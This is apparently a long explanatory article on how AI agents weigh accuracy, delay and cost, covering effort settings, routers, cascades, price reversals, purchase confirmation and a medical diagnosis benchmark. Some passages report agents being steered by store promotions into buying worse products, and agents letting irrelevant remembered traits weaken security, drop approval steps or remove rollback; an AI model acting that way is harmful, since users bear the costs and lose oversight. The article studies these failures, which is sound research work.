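Verification accounts for most of the improvement in the large catalogs. The record alone produced one success in 15 runs, since an agent that stops on the first page of results gains little from an accurate statement of the user's objective. Adding the record to the verification tool raised successes from ten to 12, too small a difference to show that the record helped. Li and colleagues don't report repeating the word-order test with the record, so the record's effect on invented priorities remains unclear.

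The full method also took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent, so a user who wants a cheap item bought quickly might reasonably decline the extra checking. More time alone doesn't explain the gains, because the prompt took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent and achieved much less. The method depends on a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4.2% with it.

Every task in CAVEAT has a product that is best on all preferences, so the benchmark can't show what an agent should do when the frontier contains several products. The record prevents the agent from inventing an exchange rate between preferences, but the user still has to supply one.

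### What an effort setting promises

OpenAI says its effort setting "guides the model on how much to think". The levels run from none to max, and each model accepts only some of them. Lower levels favor speed and use fewer tokens, while higher levels favor quality. Within a level, the model reasons less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The setting therefore doesn't fix the number of tokens, the waiting time, the price or the accuracy.

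OpenAI advises developers to use xhigh, the level below max, only if their own tests show a clear benefit. When developers move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends testing their current level and the one below it, because the newer model may do as well with fewer tokens. So a level's name is a poor guide to how much work a different model will do.

The default effort level also varies by model. Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type* lists it as none for GPT-5.1 and medium for earlier models. A developer who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without ever having set the effort level would have turned reasoning off just by changing the model's name. GPT-6 Astra handles a similar mismatch better, because it rejects a request for no reasoning with an error that the developer can see.

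Other companies' settings don't correspond exactly to OpenAI's. A personal blog post, maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), explains that Claude's single effort setting affects reasoning, text and tool calls together, whereas OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning and answer length. If so, a developer who wants thorough research and a two-line answer can request both through OpenAI's settings but has to state part of that request in the prompt for Claude. For Google's models, the evidence about edge cases is anecdotal. In *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3 Flash rejected the level "minimal" although the documentation listed it.

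The effort setting can also change behavior that its name doesn't suggest, such as how easily advertising misleads an agent. On 20 tasks in the steered general store, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. The share of runs in which it bought a product the store was promoting fell from 38.3% to 8.3%. Without steering, it found the best product every time even at low effort. A developer who tested only on neutral pages would see no drawback to low effort and would release an agent that advertising could mislead.

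More effort doesn't reliably solve this problem. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but was at 48.3% at high. In the catalogs of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best product in 90.0% of neutral runs but in none of 50 steered runs. A higher effort setting increases the agent's reasoning, but the agent still has to receive the user's priority separately.

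### When remembered preferences leak into other tasks

A user's remembered preference may be real but irrelevant to the current task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* measures what happens when an agent applies such a preference anyway. The researchers created 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each, the agent chooses settings for a professional tool while it has access to a few notes about the user's private life. For example, one user likes to skim novels, which is no reason for the agent to choose a quick check when it decides how thoroughly to validate a product catalog before merging it into a live system.

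The researchers ran each scenario with no personal notes, with neutral notes and with notes that reflected one personality trait. They then counted how many of the critical settings moved from their values without notes to worse ones. With neutral notes, the share was between 5% and 12%, depending on the model. With trait notes, it was between 38% and 83%. Averaging the published results over all eight models gives these figures for each trait:

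| Remembered trait | Typical change to the tool's settings | Worse settings with neutral notes | Worse settings with trait notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the cheapest option | Cheaper service tiers, fewer retries | 7% | 69% |
| Hates waiting | Shorter time limits, no validation | 8% | 65% |
| Comfortable with risk | Weaker security, no way to roll back | 6% | 64% |
| Likes things simple | Less logging, missing metadata | 7% | 60% |
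| Self-reliant | No approval step before acting | 7% | 54% |

Compared with neutral notes, always picking the cheapest option had the largest effect and self-reliance the smallest, though the effects differed only modestly between traits. The agent had only one tool each time, so the experiment shows changes in how an agent uses a tool but not which tool it would pick.

Ordinary use would probably produce lower rates than these, because the researchers rewrote each scenario over four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. Some of the drift came from shared vocabulary, as when a note about economy flights nudges the agent toward a computing tier called "economy". After the researchers swapped notes between scenarios so that no words matched in this way, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The newest of the eight models dates from March 2026, and later ones may behave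 differently.

Telling GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each note and ignore the irrelevant ones helped only partly. The share of worse settings fell from 50% to 33%. With neutral notes it was 7%, so the instruction removed about two-fifths of the excess. Another approach used a separate model to delete irrelevant notes before the agent saw them. It caught every harmful note in the original scenarios, where private life and work are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it let through about 10% of the irrelevant notes and kept only 61% of the relevant ones, so a filter like this would often discard preferences that the user wants the agent to follow.

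Memory software can make the problem worse by dropping the context in which a preference arose. It may turn "skims novels" into "prefers quick checks", which reads like a general instruction. Keeping the context seems sensible but isn't enough, since the drift occurred in the main experiment even though the notes included their context.

### When the priority is vague or missing

An agent that doesn't know the user's priority can ask, apply a default or infer the priority from other evidence. Asking makes sense when the answer could change the agent's choice and the likely improvement is worth more than the interruption.

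Suppose delay costs the user $0.002 a second and the agent is choosing between one search and the stronger model. If a correct answer is equally likely to be worth $1 or $20, an agent that can't ask which should choose the stronger model. That choice loses 87 cents if the answer is worth only $1, so finding out the true value is worth about 43 cents on average. A question that takes 30 seconds costs six cents in delay, plus some annoyance, so the agent should ask.

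If the agent is already 90% sure that the value is $1, it should choose the search, which loses $1.03 one time in ten. Asking the user is then worth about ten cents, which the annoyance could easily cancel. If the user has left for an hour, waiting for a reply costs $7.20, so the agent shouldn't wait in either case.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI suggests telling the model to finish everything it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user has something concrete to review. The model also asks questions while it continues working, which avoids most of the delay when the user is away but may waste work if the reply changes the plan.

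Other models, by contrast, rarely ask questions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, seven models could ask about tasks in which the notes described an impatient user. They did so in 72 of 735 runs, or about 10%. Kimi-K2.5, an open model, asked almost half of those questions.

An agent with a declared default acts on a published assumption and states that assumption with the result. It might report that it ran one search, which cost five cents, and that a stronger model would cost about 60 cents and take four minutes. The user can then correct the assumption in one sentence. This works well when a wrong choice is easy to reverse. For destructive or irreversible actions, asking the user first is usually safer, and OpenAI makes a similar exception in its suggested prompts.

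Developers can also set a default without noticing. In one of its suggested prompts, OpenAI tells the agent not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". A developer who copies this prompt puts completeness ahead of speed and cost for every user, including those who ask for a quick, cheap answer. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and recommends stating that the user's instructions take precedence over those in the files. Developers should give the user's words the same precedence over any default about time and money.

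An agent can infer a user's preferences from their behavior instead of asking. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users who never state how they like to work with an agent but reveal it through their behavior, such as a preference for few confirmation requests. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience, with gains of 3.6% to 11.6% for individual models. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, so the benefit to real people is uncertain.

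The word-order and memory experiments show how inference goes wrong when the evidence is weak. An agent has good reason to expect impatience from a user who has stopped several long searches in the same kind of task, but not from one who simply reads novels quickly. The agent should report an inferred priority just as it would a default, because the user may not know that it made an inference.

One question at the start may not be enough, since people discover some preferences only when they see the options. A traveler may not realize that a checked bag matters until the agent finds a fare that includes one, or may set a budget that no flight meets. *ACCORD* (2026) tests how agents handle such situations in 200 shopping and travel scenarios. Even the best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of the simulated user's preferences in fewer than 30% of cases. The agents struggled most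 with newly formed and impossible preferences. Making them decide explicitly at every step whether to ask or act didn't improve the results.

### The case for and against requiring numbers

Requiring a number reduces the guesswork that lets the priority depend on word order or an old habit. A rough number is often enough, as in the four-option example.

However, many users have no number in mind, and a careless entry can do more harm than a vague phrase because the agent will treat it as exact. Entering numbers also takes time, and thirty seconds spent on two boxes costs this user six cents, more than the price of the search. Boxes filled in at the start will also miss any preference the user forms halfway through the task.

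Setting exact numbers is more worthwhile when one setting governs many tasks. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day can justify spending an afternoon deciding what an error and a minute of delay cost. A hard limit, such as a prepaid balance, also has to be a number.

For a single request, the agent can convert the user's words into limits, display them, and start without waiting for approval. It might read "quick answer, don't spend much" as less than a minute and less than ten cents. In the four-option example, only answering from memory and searching once fit those limits, and the agent can choose the search because it is more accurate. If the user wanted an answer in five seconds, they can easily spot the misunderstanding in the displayed limits and correct it.

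## Estimating what each tool will deliver, take and charge

The earlier examples gave each option's chance of being right, time and cost. A real agent has to estimate all three, and a small error can reverse the choice. In the four-option menu, a user who values a right answer at $20 should pay for the stronger model if it is right 95% of the time. If its accuracy on this kind of question is really 89%, a single search is better.

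### What the agent has to know about a tool

The agent needs to know how likely the tool is to help with the current input, which can differ greatly from the average over all inputs. It needs to know how often the tool is slow as well as its average delay. The agent also needs the full expected price, which can be many times the advertised fee.

Part of that price comes from rereading a tool's output at later steps. If a search returns 10,000 tokens at step 3 of a 20-step task, the model rereads them at each of the remaining 17 steps, adding 170,000 input tokens. At a hypothetical $1 per million input tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the rereading adds 17 cents to a search with a one-cent fee. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of eight models on coding tasks, found that input tokens account for more of the total cost than output tokens.

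Retries are another part. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the expected cost is

$$c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of a successful attempt and $c_f$ the cost of a failed one. A model that succeeds half the time, at two cents per success and six per failure, costs eight cents on average. A model that charges five cents either way and succeeds 95% of the time costs about 5.3 cents. Failures may well be the more expensive attempts, since Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get the same problem right. The formula also assumes that the agent can recognize a failure. If it can't, it saves the cost of the retry and delivers a wrong answer.

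### Where the figures come from

A tool's description usually covers what the tool does and which inputs it accepts, but seldom how often it works. A price list gives rates but not the quantities a task will use. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares models by output price, from $0.50 per million tokens for Grok 4.1 Fast to $60 for OpenAI's older o1, and notes that these figures leave out input tokens, tool fees, and discounts for caching and batches.

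An agent can estimate each tool's accuracy, speed and cost from logged runs, but it needs many of them. To tell a tool that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, it needs roughly 70 logged results for each, which makes the ten-point gap twice its standard error. The agent's past choices also bias the logs. If it has sent only hard questions to its strongest model, the logs will understate how well that model does on easy ones.

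*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) builds its estimates from logs of which tool follows which. In 322 runs of a simulated science laboratory, the agent looked around after 88.7% of its moves to a new place. AutoTool makes the next call without consulting the language model when that tool's score is high enough and the program can fill in every input. It raises a sequence's score after a success and lowers it after a failure. This adjustment matters because a model may call a tool often out of habit, so frequency alone doesn't show that the tool helps. AutoTool cut model costs by up to 30% while the agents made comparable progress on their tasks.

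### Why the model with the lower price can cost more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set the list prices of eight reasoning models against what they actually cost to run. The researchers compared pairs of models on whole benchmarks, and in 32% of these comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more to run. A Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, reports this as 32% of "cases" after mentioning more than 6,800 tasks, which could be misread as a count of individual tasks. The first version of the study, from March, compared 28 pairs on nine benchmarks and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The May revision extended the study to 12 benchmarks, including agent tasks, and reported the 32% figure.

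Two models from the March version show how much the result depends on the work. The list price here is the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $3.50 | $15.75 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | $16.50 | $68.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | $176.50 | $253.50 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | $162.60 | $51.20 |
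| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | $219.50 | $35.10 |
| All nine benchmarks | $643 | $527 |

Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on five of the nine benchmarks, and its total cost is higher mainly because of MMLU-Pro. Without that benchmark, it would have cost about $424, against $492 for GPT-5.2. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the workload, so a developer can't tell from the totals alone.

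The cause is mostly reasoning tokens (also called thinking tokens). On one competition problem about a lottery, both models reached the right answer by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000, so Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. On agent tasks, the number of steps matters too. The Wall Street Journal article describes a task that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed in 85 steps for $1, while the lower-priced Flash model took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed. This may be an anomaly, according to the article.

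In the study's most extreme result, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite having a lower list price. This result deserves less weight because Haiku produced almost no thinking tokens, so the ratio mainly reflects the difference between reasoning at length and hardly reasoning at all. The study's costs also include wrong answers, so a model that costs more in total may still cost less per correct answer. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but the reason for estimating cost from actual token use still applies.

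Settings can change the cost of a call even when the model and its list price stay the same. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 30 competition problems, running each problem five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. Asking for high effort added about one cent per call, with a plausible range of 0.2 to two cents. An estimate from logs is therefore valid only for the settings the agent used when it collected them.

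### The same prompt can cost several times as much on another run

Chen and colleagues ran each question from the AIME, a mathematics competition, six times on three models to separate the difficulty of the question from the randomness of the model. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The spread is wider in coding tasks with many steps, where *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports runs of the same task that differ by up to 30 times in total tokens.

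Better prediction can remove only some of this uncertainty. Using prompt length to predict cost was hardly better than always guessing the model's average cost. Averaging the costs of the five most similar past questions reduced the typical error by 23%, from about 4.0 cents to 3.1. Some of the remaining error comes from variation between identical runs, whose standard deviation averaged 29% of the mean. No predictor can remove this part, because it can't tell in advance which of six identical runs will be the expensive one. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a perfect predictor would be off by at least 29% on average, which is slightly too high because the average error is normally smaller than the standard deviation.

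A Google spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the fluctuation averages out over a large volume of varied work. That is fair for run-to-run variation, and a company with thousands of tasks can plan with the mean. But averaging doesn't remove the price reversals, which appear in totals over whole benchmarks, and it doesn't help a user who has set a cap on a single task.

### Routers choose a model in advance

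A router, such as RouteAlign, reads a request and picks one model to answer it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An encoder turns the request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists.
2. A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering correctly. The simplest version finds similar past requests and checks which models got them right.
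3. The router subtracts a charge for cost and calls the model with the highest score:

$$U = (1-\lambda)\,\hat p - \lambda\,\tilde c$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer, $\tilde c$ is the rescaled cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. If the user has put a dollar value $V$ on a correct answer, the agent can use $V\hat p - c$ instead, without rescaling the cost $c$.

The second step is the weak one. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, ignoring cost. The best five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and a simple method that looks up similar requests ranked in the top two on every benchmark. The best router still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect one, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall, and failed to identify the questions where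 a usually weaker model succeeds. On a benchmark with nine models, about 65% of the shortfall came from the 14% of questions that at most three models got right. Ten times as much training data, together with larger encoders and more thorough training, added only 1.24 points on average.

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 33 models. Several recent routers, including the commercial OpenRouter, failed to reliably beat the best single model or to match its accuracy at a lower cost. For the small models in that test, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for perfect selection. Using each benchmark's best model for all its questions would have achieved 73.1%.

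The accuracy of perfect selection may be partly luck, since a weak model sometimes guesses right once and fails on the next attempt. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that none of its routers beat the best single model on unfamiliar kinds of questions when cost didn't count. Lu and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers per model and taking the majority answer. The accuracy of perfect selection fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gain that routers miss on their benchmark is real, although routers can't yet capture it from the question alone. A developer who knows the subject of the requests can get most of the available gain by picking one good model per subject.

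### Cascades start cheap and escalate

A cascade calls a cheap model first, estimates whether its answer is right, and calls a stronger model only if confidence is too low. In that case, the user pays for both calls.

In the four-option menu, the cheap attempt could be one search (85% right, 30 seconds, five cents) and the fallback the stronger model (95% right, 240 seconds, 60 cents). Out of 100 tasks, the search gets 15 wrong. Suppose a free confidence check flags 20 answers, of which 12 are wrong and eight right, and the stronger model then gets 16 of those 20 harder tasks right. The cascade keeps 77 right answers from the search and adds these 16, for a total of 93. Its average cost is $0.05 + 0.2 × $0.60 = $0.17, and its average time is 30 + 0.2 × 240 = 78 seconds. If each second of delay costs $0.002, the cascade beats both the search alone and the stronger model alone whenever a right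 answer is worth between $2.70 and $37.70.

The cascade's advantage comes entirely from the check's ability to pick out wrong answers. If the check flagged 20 answers at random, accuracy would drop to 87% at the same cost, and the cascade wouldn't be the best choice however much a right answer was worth. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) also identifies quality estimation as critical to both routing and cascading.

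A router that picked the same 20 tasks in advance would avoid the wasted searches, but would save only a cent and six seconds per task on average. The cascade is therefore the better choice here if seeing an answer makes errors even slightly easier to spot. This is plausible because the question alone gives routers little information, and Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt. Cascades work best when the first attempt is cheap and the answer can be checked reliably, for example by running tests on code.

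A router is better when a failed first attempt does harm or takes too long. The cascade takes 270 seconds on each task it escalates, so it would miss a 255-second deadline on one task in five, while calling the stronger model directly would meet it. Cascades are also unsuitable when the first attempt can't be undone, such as booking a flight.

*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trained a cascade over 13 models that averaged 68.8%, 0.97 points above the best router and 3.69 above GPT-5, the strongest single model in its pool. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks, and the cascade cost more in total than either alternative at that setting. Users who put accuracy well ahead of cost may accept the extra cost, but the result doesn't support using a cascade to save money.

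The two methods can also be combined. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes cascade routing, which chooses the best next model after each answer and can skip or reorder models. It could send an obviously hard request straight to the strongest model and start with a cheap model for the rest. A developer might instead let a language model decide how to delegate, but the ToolOrchestra experiments found that prompted models have their own delegation habits.

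### Choosing among providers of the same tool

After an agent has decided to search the web, it may still have several search services to choose from. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, built a router for this choice. It scores each provider as

$$\text{score} = \frac{u}{1 + \tau / L}$$

where $u$ is the expected quality of the answer from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is the expected delay and $L$ is a reference delay, which they set to 1.5 seconds.

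The router predicts each provider's quality from the content of the query and tracks each provider's delay with a running average that gives recent calls more weight. It adds a bonus for providers whose quality is still uncertain, so that it sometimes calls them. After each call, a small language model grades the result, and the router updates its estimates for the provider it called. It learns nothing about the other providers, because it doesn't receive their results for that query.

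Chu and colleagues tested the router under changing load by simulating providers that slow down suddenly and recover, take turns being overloaded, have random bursts of delay, or drift gradually. In the sudden slowdown, the learning router took 409 milliseconds on average, compared with 783 for always using one fixed search provider. Its answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, was also higher, at 0.594 compared with 0.558. Across all four patterns, the router scored 2.2 points higher than a learning method that responds to load but ignores the query's content.

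On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, the advantage over the same load-aware method was about 17.5 points. That method kept choosing one of the three providers that was fast but right only 12% of the time. It adds a weighted quality score to a weighted penalty for delay, and Chu and colleagues argue that this addition lets speed make up for a poor answer. In their example, quality has a weight of 0.4 and delay a weight of 0.6. A provider with quality 0.1 and no delay scores 0.04, while one with quality 0.65 that takes the full 1.5 seconds scores −0.34.

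The poor result in that example is mostly due to the weights. They imply that waiting 1.5 seconds is as bad as losing one and a half perfect answers, which few users would accept. When Chu and colleagues raised the weight on quality to 0.9, the load-aware method improved to 56.5%, and an additive router that also uses the query reached 58.9%, compared with 59.8% for theirs. So their formula is a safer default when nobody has set the weights carefully, but it scores less than a percentage point higher than a well-tuned weighted sum.

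The formula also doesn't account for the stakes, because doubling the value of a right answer doubles every provider's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A user can express urgency only through $L$, and in the search test, raising $L$ from 0.75 to 3 seconds changed the average delay by only a few milliseconds. A weighted sum with a dollar value for a right answer reflects the user's priorities more directly.

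In a live test with 30 questions, the router did no better than always using Tavily, the strongest of the three search services. Most of the other results come from replaying stored answers with simulated delays, so they show when this kind of routing can help but not how much a typical agent would gain.

### Why mean delay is the wrong estimate under a deadline

The StrategyQA test shows how misleading a mean delay can be when there is a deadline. The last column below is accuracy multiplied by the share of calls that finished within 1.5 seconds. This assumes that slow calls are as accurate as fast ones and that a late answer is worthless.

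| Method | Accuracy | Mean delay | Within 1.5 seconds | Right and in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most accurate provider | 64.5% | 1,238 ms | 70% | 45% |
| Load-aware method | 43.0% | 286 ms | 100% | 43% |
| Chu and colleagues' router | 61.0% | 645 ms | 90% | 55% |

The accuracies are averages over three load patterns. The most accurate provider has a mean delay well under the limit, but 30% of its calls exceed it.

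The mean can also overstate how long a call usually takes. In one set of 30 live calls to Tavily, the mean was 149 milliseconds, although 95% of calls took no more than about 87 milliseconds. At least one call must have taken a second or longer to raise the mean that far. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an agent that relied on the mean would rule out a provider that nearly always finishes in time.

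For a task with several steps, the agent needs the distribution of the total time. If each of ten successive calls has a 95% chance of finishing within its share of the time, and delays are independent, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Some of the other tasks will still meet the deadline because fast calls make up for slow ones. The agent can estimate how often tasks meet the deadline by repeatedly drawing a delay for each call at random from its logs and adding them up. If one overloaded server handles all the calls, their delays will tend to be long together, so the agent should draw them from the same busy period.

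### When prices, load or the tool list change

Price changes are the easiest to handle if the agent stores token counts and prices separately, because it can then recalculate every estimate as soon as a rate changes. *Position* (2026), which compares listed prices from April 2026, notes that one of DeepSeek's discounts was temporary and that repeated input costs less when it is cached. A log that records only dollars would mix these effects. A new model version is harder to handle because it may use a different number of tokens for the same work, and the agent needs new runs to find out.

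A provider's load changes faster than its prices, and a running average can be slow to reflect the change. Suppose the average gives the latest call a weight of 10%, and the provider's delay jumps from 0.3 to 3 seconds. The estimate is only 0.57 seconds after the first slow call and takes seven calls to move halfway to the new value. A higher weight would speed this up but give more influence to a single call that happened to be slow. An agent that avoids a slow provider also gets no new information about it, so it has to make occasional trial calls to find out whether the provider has recovered.

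During a complete outage, having a backup can matter more than learning. When Chu and colleagues simulated a long failure of one search provider, agents that could switch to another service on their own scored 0.400 with a fixed first choice and 0.304 with the learning router. Agents without a backup scored 0.134 and 0.254, respectively. However, the results of a fixed order of preference depend heavily on who writes it. In a test with ten providers, the answer quality of a router that followed a priority list varied by about 60 points depending on the order.

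A new tool has no logs. AutoTool can create an entry for it from the documentation alone, but the documentation can't supply a success rate. If a router chooses models by looking up similar past requests, the developer can run a new model on a sample of the stored questions before sending it real work. These runs cost money, and Li and colleagues found diminishing returns from enlarging the pool of models, while a carefully chosen subset could do substantially better.

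## How the domain and the stakes change the choice

An agent needs to know how much a mistake would hurt, even when it has good estimates of each tool's accuracy, delay and price. In the four-option menu, the stronger model becomes the best choice once a right answer is worth more than $9.70. A right answer to a question about a medicine can be worth more or less than that, depending on who asks. A student revising for an exam loses little from a wrong answer, while a nurse about to give an injection could harm a patient.

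Users seldom state this value, so the agent has to estimate it from what it can observe.

| What the agent can observe | Where it enters the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | A first guess at the loss from an error | A drug dose starts higher than a café recommendation |
| Who bears the error | The loss, including harm to other people | A nurse's question affects a patient |
| Sum involved | The loss, and a cap on what the agent may commit | A $400 ticket for the wrong day |
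| Whether anyone can undo the action | The loss, and a required confirmation if nobody can | Deleting the only copy of a file |
| Deadline | A cap on time | A train that leaves in three minutes |

The domain is the weakest of these clues, because the student and the nurse may type the same words. It is a useful default until the agent learns who will act on the answer. If the user has said how much a right answer is worth, the agent should normally use that value unchanged. Raising a stated $20 because the question mentions a medicine would count the stakes twice.

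### Undoing a mistake

A purchase price overstates the loss from an error if the user can get the money back. Suppose the user notices an error in time with probability $q$, undoing it costs $u$, and an error that stands costs $L$. The expected loss from an error is

$$q\,u + (1-q)\,L$$

Suppose an agent books a $400 flight for the wrong day. If the ticket is refundable, the user has a 90% chance of noticing in time, and canceling takes $5 worth of trouble, the expected loss is $44.50. If the ticket is non-refundable, the loss is $400. Suppose also that asking the user to confirm takes 50 cents' worth of attention and would catch any error. Asking is then worthwhile for the refundable ticket if the chance of an error is above 1.1%, and for the non-refundable one if it is above 0.125%. An agent that picks the wrong day once in 200 bookings should ask before booking the non-refundable ticket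 and can skip the question for the refundable one.

An agent is unlikely to know its own error rate that precisely. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.125% would take about 2,400 logged bookings without a mistake. Requiring confirmation for every irreversible action is therefore safer than calculating whether to ask.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan tested whether models react to features like these in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026). They asked 16 models to buy clothes or book hotel rooms, and changed one feature of a purchase at a time while keeping the product the same. They also varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only when certain to just buying the best match.

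Price affected the models' decisions almost only when it exceeded the user's limit. Under the three freer instructions, they went ahead with 91% to 99% of purchases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they almost never bought. This follows the user's limit literally, but a mistaken purchase near the limit costs more than one far below it, so an agent that considered the possible loss would check expensive purchases more often.

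The effect of return terms depended heavily on the instruction. The models held back from 92% of final-sale clothing purchases under the most cautious instruction and 17% under the most permissive. For non-refundable rooms, the figure fell from 81% to 10%. Much of the fall occurred because the models became more willing to buy in general, since the same change of instruction raised purchases of an item with nothing wrong from 34% to 97%.

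Shimizu and colleagues also asked 15 people to play the shopper and mark the furthest step they would allow without confirmation. Even when everything about the purchase was favorable, they withheld automatic buying in 37 of 63 judgments. They allowed it in half of the hotel cases but only a quarter of the clothing cases. Hotel rooms usually cost more than clothes, so a developer who ranked fields by the money involved would have predicted the opposite.

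The people also disagreed with one another, so no single rule for allowing automatic purchases would suit them all. A simple statistical model fitted to 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%. But for the one person who labeled every case, a classifier trained on either clothing or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time in that field and only about 31% of the time in the other.

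### Medical diagnosis, with a price on every test

Medicine is a good place to study the trade-off because each test has a price and a wrong diagnosis can cost much more than any test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft AI paper by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises.

Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or model can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. In early trials, it replied "Not Available" when the published case didn't include a test, which revealed that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the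 case. Physicians reviewed 508 replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

A series of questions counts as one visit and costs $300. Test prices are those a large American health system charged in 2023. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
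|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrated o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrated o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrated o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the orchestrated system, MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The version with a budget can also cancel a test after seeing its price.

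One patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Ordinary o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The stakes determine which version to use. Moving from the budgeted version to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost by $4,788 per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. This would be worth paying if most of the missed diseases were fatal but treatable, and hard to justify if they were mild or had no treatment. On a plot of accuracy against cost, the version with no budget falls slightly below the line between the other two, so it would not be the best choice at any fixed dollar value for a correct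 diagnosis. That result is fragile, because the version with no budget solved only six more cases than the budgeted version and 11 fewer than the combined panels.

In this setting, "keep it cheap" also mainly means avoiding unnecessary tests. Running the model costs about 15 cents a case, so an agent that saved tokens but ordered one unnecessary scan would have followed the instruction badly. Speed conflicts with cost too. On 56 recent cases, the panel reached the same accuracy whether it requested tests in batches or one at a time. Requesting them one at a time cost $3,991 on average instead of $5,084, because each result could make a later test unnecessary. But a real patient would have to wait for each result. The benchmark's costs include that wait, and the pain and risk of a biopsy, only to the extent that test prices reflect them.

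The figures are a limited guide to ordinary care because the journal chooses difficult, instructive cases. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a test is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The test would produce about 50 false alarms for each patient it correctly identified, and each false alarm could lead to more tests. An agent tuned on the journal's cases might order that test routinely.

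The comparison is also harsh on the physicians, who were generalists and would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers barred them from using search engines. The physicians worked only on the 56 recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. The models tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference probably didn't favor them. Nori and colleagues call for tests in everyday clinics before anyone treats the results as evidence of clinical benefit.

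### A quick answer about a drug dose

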